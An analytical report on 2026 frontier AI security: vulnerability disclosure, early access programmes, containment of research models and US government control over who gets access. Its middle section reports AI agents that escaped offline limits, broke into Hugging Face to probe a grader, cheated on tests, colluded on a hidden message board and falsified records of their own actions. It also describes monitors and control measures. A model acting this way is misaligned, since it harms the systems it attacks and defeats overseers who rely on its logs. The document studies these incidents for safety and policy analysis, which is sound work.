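The flaws stayed secret until the day before the patch. On 20 October an anonymous post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News and was removed, but screenshots had already reached social media. A security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that PHP brought its release forward by a day as a result. He adds that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to know what to do.

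At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the patch. The headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) even included the claim that the exploit "ravages servers". But Whittaker, writing on 30 October, found that the expected first wave of mass hacks had not come. These reports are less contradictory than they look, because automated attacks on many servers can produce mass activity without many successful break-ins. Many servers remained unpatched, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the alarm had been justified.

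The case supports giving large defenders early notice, since the biggest hosts could protect millions of sites at once. It is weaker evidence for restricting access to a model. The Next Web reported that the researchers' audits used OpenAI's and Google's models, so Anthropic could not have prevented the discovery by restricting Mythos. Whittaker thinks defenders were lucky that the two flaws were hard to exploit. Flaws that were easier to exploit might have led to mass attacks within hours of the leak, even with the same preparation.

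### Have attacks grown with discoveries?

The share of known flaws that attackers exploit has not grown so far, though one might expect it to if AI helped attackers more than defenders. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, while the share exploited stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady instead of jumping as feared, but the number they exploit has roughly doubled along with discoveries. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 last year, when the total was less than half as large. If AI mostly adds minor flaws to the total, a steady share could also hide an increase in attacks on serious ones.

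Attackers have exploited few of the flaws found through Glasswing and Anthropic's other work. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, including one in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, one would expect about six. If the flaws were otherwise typical, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer exploited.

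Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and attackers have had less time to exploit flaws published late in the year.

A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the damage, since one flaw in a popular product can affect more people than a hundred others. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported growing concern in late November after recent outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere. It is too early to conclude that AI has left overall losses unchanged, to blame it for every outage, or to credit Glasswing with preventing other attacks.

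### How long the head start lasts

Restrictions on access to Mythos Preview failed almost immediately, at least on a small scale. Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that unauthorised users in a private Discord group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly got in with details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. If intruders have access but no copy of the weights, the developer can still shut them out. But if defenders' head start depends on every partner and supplier keeping its accounts secure, a few skilled attackers may get access before defenders have patched anything.

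For everyone else, it ends when a comparable model becomes available without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, though it had a reason to stress the urgency. Lambert estimated in July that the best open models trail the best closed ones by three to five months. That suggests a shorter wait, but the estimate covers general ability, and hacking skill may spread at a different speed.

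On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software vulnerabilities, the best result rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's cheaper models have caught up with its largest model even faster. Opus 5.5, which outscored Mythos 5.1 on a hacking test with its safeguards off, was available to verified users by 6 October, five weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. Rivals without Anthropic's methods will need longer, but the result shows that a capability can stop being exclusive to the largest model within weeks.

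Some people think the lead was always small. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In one independent test, all eight open-weight models, including a tiny one, identified a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. However, recognising a known flaw is much easier than searching a whole operating system for an unknown one. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many vulnerabilities but says they are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Mozilla's tenfold increase is consistent with this claim, but the comparison involves different versions of Firefox as well as different models.

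Other people are finding some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases were harmless because the first finders reported or fixed the flaws. An attacker would have kept the flaw secret, so the number found independently could be higher than 18.

Distillation could shorten the lead further. The Next Web reported that the US agencies' September advisory named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A US official told Reuters in November that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which is closer to Lambert and Ball's view.

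Keeping a model private stops rivals from training on its answers, but releasing a version with safeguards lets them train on some of them. Fable's classifiers redirect requests to write exploits but have to allow ordinary programming. If hacking skill comes from general programming ability, as Anthropic believes, a rival's model that learned to program better from Fable's harmless answers might also get better at hacking. Anthropic tries to detect this kind of training, called distillation, but a patient rival can spread its requests over many accounts.

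Even by the longest of these estimates, a comparable model would arrive in June 2027, 14 months after Glasswing began. At the recent rate, maintainers would need about three times that long to fix just the flaws already reported. Early access can still prevent a great deal of harm if they use those 14 months to fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software, but it can't secure most software before attackers catch up unless patching becomes much faster.

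### Biology needs more time

A software developer can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost, and once users install it, that flaw is closed. Biological defences are much slower. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally quick, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. This fits Anthropic's worry that a defence against weaponised viruses would take years.

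If an effective defence takes three years and open-weight models catch up in 6 to 12 months, the head start covers between a sixth and a third of the time needed. A single developer can't close that gap by keeping its own model restricted for longer, because attackers could use another developer's. Every developer with a comparable model, including those that now publish their weights, would have to restrict the same capabilities.

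Early access also helps biologists less than it helps software developers. When Mythos finds a flaw in a browser, the maintainers know exactly what to repair. But a model that designs a virus able to evade immunity doesn't also provide a vaccine, and a vaccine that scientists develop may fail against a slightly different design. The software industry's convention of publishing a flaw after 90 days would be reckless for a pathogen that nobody can treat yet.

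Defenders could make better use of the time by working on protection against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this depends on money and construction, so a stronger model would help with only parts of it. Anthropic's access programme for life scientists had barely started in August, and it has produced no record like Glasswing's. The argument for early access in biology therefore still has little evidence behind it. There is a stronger case for keeping the most dangerous functions closed in biology than in software.

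### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing number is the rate at which other people find flaws that Anthropic already knows about. If they rediscover 1% a month, half the flaws will still be secret after more than five years, and maintainers will have time to work slowly. At 10% a month, others will have found half of them in less than seven months. Anthropic's ledger could help researchers measure this rate, because it gives a date and a hash for each flaw. The hash is a code that lets others check later that the details haven't changed, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to run this check. Once the details are public, researchers could compare Anthropic's date with the date of the first independent discovery or attack.

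They would also need to know how soon users installed each patch and what the partners fixed in their own products. Microsoft, Cisco and the others could publish monthly totals of fixed flaws by severity without revealing where the flaws were. An independent laboratory could measure how far open-weight models lag behind Mythos by testing whether each new one can find the same unpublished flaws that Mythos found, and recording when one first finds most of them.

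None of this would show what would have happened without early access. Anthropic could test that in its next expansion. If it had more qualified applicants than it could admit at once, it could choose by lottery who got access first, then have independent testers attack both groups' systems six months later. If the testers broke into both groups' systems equally often, the head start would have done very little to improve security.

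## Can research be contained while the public waits?

Giving defenders a head start depends on laboratories keeping control of their models until public release. Supporters of contained research assume that they can. The best evidence so far on whether they can comes from July 2026, when agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

### What containment has to achieve

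To contain its research, a laboratory must prevent thieves from copying the model, the model from acting outside its permitted bounds, and the model's faults from passing into the models it helps to build. Restricting public access does very little to prevent the last two. For that reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release is not enough.

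Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates customers' use of its models as less likely to lead to a catastrophe caused by misalignment than Anthropic's own use of them.

Public evidence is scarcest on theft. A thief copies a model's weights and leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any company could keep out the most capable states. The July incident also gives some reason for concern. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a human intruder with the same access would have been well placed to look for model weights.

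### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them without all the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop.

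The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways round both restrictions. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined the case at OpenAI's offices over six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal systems.

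The agents wanted to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon got the answers illegitimately, but they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

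Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left, and a few tried to obstruct it. Others had the same doubts but carried on. One agent stopped because it thought it lacked permission, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents did this to fool a grader, but a company's safety staff depend on the same kind of records.

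### Two months of missed warnings

The first message from one agent to others appeared on 12 May, during training. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that OpenAI let the run continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service, which failed. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board, and the agents soon built another.

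Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July, 69 days after the first message.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have helped. In many training runs and most internal coding work, they read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but the company had not switched them on for these tests. It later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, which means the internal tests were less well protected in this respect than the public product.

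The same conflict will arise with later models. To learn the worst a model can do, a developer has to remove at least some of its safeguards before knowing how strong the containment needs to be.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and alignment, built more isolated test environments and tightened access to weights. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

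OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its stronger Astra models, the rule also covers all other work with tools. When the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them.

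OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but probably too favourable, because the company had already used the incident to improve them. A fair test would use an attack that the monitors' designers had never seen. The outside investigators have not confirmed the repairs, since their remit excluded OpenAI's planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

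OpenAI reports that the repairs also caused significant expense and delays to its frontier research. This is awkward for supporters of contained research, who want the laboratory to be both secure and fast. OpenAI had to choose between the two, and it slowed its research to make the laboratory more secure.

### Similar failures elsewhere

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The outside company that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. Attacking a target believed to be simulated is less alarming than knowingly attacking a real one, but Anthropic didn't blame only the faulty connection. Its *Improving our alignment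 and security efforts* (2026) also cites the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case in August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a milder case in July, when it paused a pre-release model that had left its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

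Anthropic's search for incidents shows how easily a company can overlook them. It first looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. A fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts came from work in which Claude had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the rate among risky tests must be far higher than four in 481 million.

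### Faults that survive into the next model

Training can strengthen a fault without anyone intending it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often during the run. OpenAI thinks they learned to communicate in legitimate group exercises and then did so where they weren't supposed to.

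Anthropic's reports on earlier models had already described the two alignment faults behind its incidents, so the faults had outlasted attempts to remove them. The same training methods could produce the same faults each time, so their persistence doesn't prove that one model passed them to the next, as Lifland fears could happen.

Developers can't rely on a short review to catch such faults before internal use begins. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began using it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Even with a longer waiting period, testers would have to reproduce the long, complicated jobs in which such faults emerge.

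### The release that OpenAI halted

In late September OpenAI stopped the launch of a new model that had fallen short in safety tests of whether it stayed within its task and permissions and whether it accurately told users what it had done. The agents in July had failed in much the same way, so OpenAI had evidently not eliminated the problem in two months. But this time OpenAI found the fault in testing, before release.

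Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the halt but couldn't judge the danger. Fazl Barez of Oxford said OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He also warned that a model trained to do better on the tests it had failed might still misbehave elsewhere. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought such faults were a real risk to the public, particularly when many agents work together, but said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

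Outsiders could therefore tell that OpenAI was willing to delay a product. They couldn't tell how often the model had failed, how serious the failures were, or whether the company's threshold was strict. Halting a release also doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model, so the decision is better evidence about restricted release than about containment.

### How far ahead the internal models are

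Brinton estimated that Anthropic's best internal model was about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the Epoch Capabilities Index from February to September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 5 points is a little over four months of progress.

A rough check gives a similar answer. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for 15 weeks by the time it released Fable 5. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by about 4 points in that time.

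The conversion into months is uncertain, because progress was probably faster in 2026. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. By that measure, 5 points is only two and a half months. The scores are also imprecise. For several earlier models, Epoch's 90% confidence intervals are 3 to 5 points wide, so a 5-point difference between two models is not much larger than the uncertainty about either one.

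The gap also changes with each launch. In mid-July, Anthropic's strongest model was again unreleased, but it was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

A lead of a few months is short compared with the years that some critics of secret research fear. But outside researchers still study an older model while the laboratory relies on a better one. A fault found only in the newer model may have shaped months of research before outside researchers see it.

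### How much of the research AI does

In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running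 a finished model.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so 46% isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Agents are also much less reliable on long projects. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks, each of which must succeed at the first attempt. If the chances are independent, agents would complete about 2% of these projects alone at October's rate, and less than 0.1% at March's.

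For now, people take part in nearly every substantial project and have many chances to notice a fault. Laboratories will find it harder to rely on this for containment as agents improve and need help less often. OpenAI's agents were already good at monitoring training runs. This could improve safety if the agents are trustworthy, but it could also let a faulty model help check the next one.

### Why METR thinks the risk is low

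METR has examined Anthropic's containment from outside. The company's August risk report concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

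Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared, which left METR less confident than an ordinary reader would be. METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

The limits of a model's ability offer only temporary reassurance, and they are getting harder to confirm. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks, including some that no public model it had tested had solved. The tasks weren't hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

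By November METR was more cautious about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evidence behind such judgements is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

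This is a reasonable worry for a contained laboratory, but it means that the better the laboratory guards its research, the less it can publish to show that its containment works. Embedded evaluators would ease this problem, though the public would have to accept their conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

### Repaired, or likely to fail again?

On the hopeful reading, OpenAI's failure was mild and had ordinary causes. The company gave agents impossible tasks, left its monitors off and ignored early warnings. The agents were trying to get a better test score and showed no sign of a long-term plan against people. OpenAI now monitors such tests and has clearer rules for stopping them, and it withheld a flawed model in September. Aviation became safer in the same way, as investigators found the causes of accidents and airlines corrected them.

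On a pessimistic reading, these causes mattered only because the models had become capable enough to exploit them. Companies have always misconfigured tests, but older models couldn't do much with the mistakes. A stronger model could exploit smaller mistakes, act faster and leave fewer traces. One of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident "might be the last one we get", meaning the last major warning. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

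Before the July incident, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission, but probably couldn't make one that would survive a serious attempt to shut it down. The July incident fits that description well, since the agents worked unnoticed for days and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening.

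The hopeful reading better explains what happened in July. OpenAI had effective safeguards but failed to use them, which is a problem it can fix. But contained research also requires safeguards that will hold for the next model, and on that point the pessimists have the stronger case. METR attributes today's low risk mainly to limited capability, and fast research removes that protection. Under the hopeful reading, a laboratory could reasonably continue if it tested its containment before each increase in capability and stopped when the containment fell short, but it couldn't reasonably promise to go as fast as possible.

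### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most direct test would be a series of surprise drills. A separate team would have agents attempt forbidden actions during real internal work, without telling the staff who respond to alerts. The laboratory would record how many attempts the monitors caught and how long people took to stop them, then repeat the drill with each new model. Results that stayed good as models became stronger would strongly support the hopeful reading, but if the monitors caught fewer attempts with each generation, what happened in July would look like an early example of a growing problem.

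Even if monitors caught all of 100 independent attempts in drills, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That rate would be acceptable for minor cheating but not for the theft of a dangerous model. The drills would also have to include new methods of attack, because a monitor can do well on familiar ones and miss new ones.

Investigators could learn more about the causes by running the same models again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says they would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data for similar incidents. Investigators could then retrain a model without parts of that data. If removing the impossible tasks or the group exercises stopped the misbehaviour, even in unfamiliar situations, OpenAI would have found a fault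 it could correct. If the misbehaviour returned whenever a capable model faced a hard enough task, developers would have to assume that their next model would do it too.

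## Who decides who gets access?

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the first users itself. By the end of June, the US Commerce Department had its own list of organisations that could use the model's successor, and federal officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time, although Congress had passed no law giving the government this role.

### A voluntary review before release

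President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and PBS reported that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers can ask whether an unreleased model is covered, let the government use it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and choose those partners with the government.

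The 30-day limit applies only to the government's period of access. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. It also defines covered models by hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The order has little legal force of its own. It expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security explains that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that officials left off the list of partners could not use it to sue them. But it leaves intact departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

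### Nineteen days without Fable

Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because the law may treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as exporting it.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationalities.

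The trade publication Capacity reports that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials set off the crackdown. Amazon was one of Anthropic's early-access partners.

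In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow weakness justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

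Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, so its account needs some caution. A more reliable account is hard to put together because the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter and, as Sexton notes, never explained why it later changed its mind.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed about 100 US agencies and companies to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, his letter waived the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and for foreign employees of those organisations and Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable began to return the next day.

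The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. At the time, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed, particularly to address access by foreign nationals. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An official would describe a licence in the same way, although the June order had said it was not intended to create one.

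### OpenAI's customers, one by one

OpenAI received a government request rather than a directive. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

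The limited preview began on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the public got the model a day later, so the restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI complied, but the consultancy RANE (2026) reported that the company objected to making this kind of government approval the "long-term default".

No published order or licence compelled OpenAI to agree. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government didn't need one, because OpenAI had just seen it take a competitor's model offline. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government as a large customer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that this amounts to de facto licensing, so the criticism comes from more than one side of politics. The Brennan Center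 (2026), a legal policy institute, had warned on 16 June that the "chaotic" Fable ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

The companies objected more to the unpredictability of the government's role than to the role itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written process for reviewing new models.

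### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished that process on 1 August and kept it secret. The White House previewed it to selected technology companies but generally excluded smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

Developers of cheaper open models may have less to fear from the White House's AI vetting plan than its secrecy suggests. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that these models would be exempt from review. The exemption would spare small laboratories a burden and may do little harm while open models trail the best closed ones. But a model's price is a poor measure of its danger and, unlike a closed model, an open one cannot be withdrawn after its release.

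On 9 September more than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but want to know the standards, the requirements and how the review works. They argue that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress can't legislate well without seeing what the government already does.

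CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed the next day that the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, confirmed the same on 13 October and noted that, among other things, it was still unknown which models the framework covers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, is public but much vaguer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

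The accord is mainly about how companies police themselves, so it did little to settle who chooses the users. Formally, the companies still choose them, but they now know that the government can shut a model off within hours. The accord also mentions future laws or regulations in passing, which leaves room for something stricter. Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

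### Who could block a release, and who could object

Sexton wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a mandatory review, and a model that failed it would not go on sale. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be as reversible as possible.

One candidate for reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already tests models when developers volunteer them. As a government body, it could use classified information more easily than a private firm. But its budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million. He also acknowledges that agencies can take years to decide while new models appear every few months, and that a president could interfere with a reviewer inside the executive branch.

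The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would instead license private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. Private auditors might be faster and less political, but the laboratories would pay them, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Sexton's main complaint is that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The bill also leaves the emergency decision to the Commerce Secretary, who issued the Fable directive.

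Anthropic's own proposal spends more effort on limiting the regulator. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. It then offers several safeguards that lawmakers could combine:

- The agency would have to ask a court to impose these penalties, with temporary orders available in an emergency.
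- It could act only on specified violations, such as a missing risk report or an inadequate outside evaluation, and not on its own assessment of the risk.
- It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure.

Under these rules, the government would have had to name a violation in the Fable case, and Anthropic could have asked a judge why other models with the same ability stayed on sale. But the second safeguard would leave an agency with no direct way to act on a significant risk it had found itself if neither the developer nor its evaluator had reported one. The choice of evaluator would then decide most cases. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

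Project Glasswing suggests another possible design, in which a standing group of organisations, admitted under published rules, would get early access to every new frontier model and publish reports on what they found. Outsiders would depend less on the developer's own account. The group couldn't block a release unless a law or contract gave it that power, and a developer that paid for its members' access could put pressure on them.

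The designs treat rejected applicants and small companies quite differently:

| Design | Who may appeal | Who is liable | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | A rejected user can ask the company to reconsider. | Developers and users, under ordinary law | No review of its own models, but it must apply for access to other companies' restricted ones |
| The June 2026 order | Nobody gains a right to sue. | The order adds no new liability. | It may be exempt, but can't read the rules to find out. |
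| Mandatory review (Sexton) | Blocks are temporary and reversible, with no set route of appeal. | The memo proposes no liability rule. | Potentially high, since the rules depend on the model and not on the company's income |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers can go to court quickly. Rejected users get no special route. | Developers remain liable under state law even if they comply, and fines rise with revenue. | None below the size thresholds |
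| Standing early-access group | The group would need its own procedure. | Ordinary law, unless a contract divides the risk | Staff time to test models and write reports, if it joins |

All of these designs define the developer's rights more fully than the user's. None gives a security firm a clear right to an explanation when a company or an official denies it access, even though the firm may lose business to an approved competitor.

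The cost of review falls hardest on small developers because much of it doesn't depend on company size. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $10 million. Delays also hurt small developers more, because a large laboratory can keep selling its older models during a 30-day review, while a start-up with a single model may have no income until the review ends.

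Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. This weakens the charge that the company wants rules to crush small competitors. But an efficient laboratory could build a dangerous model without being covered, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a third of the threshold compute. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

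### Who is left out

By early June, Glasswing had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries. The government's list for Mythos 5 had about half as many names, all American. For the few days until the controls ended, a foreign water company or hospital that had been using Anthropic's strongest models for defence would have needed an export licence to use Mythos 5.

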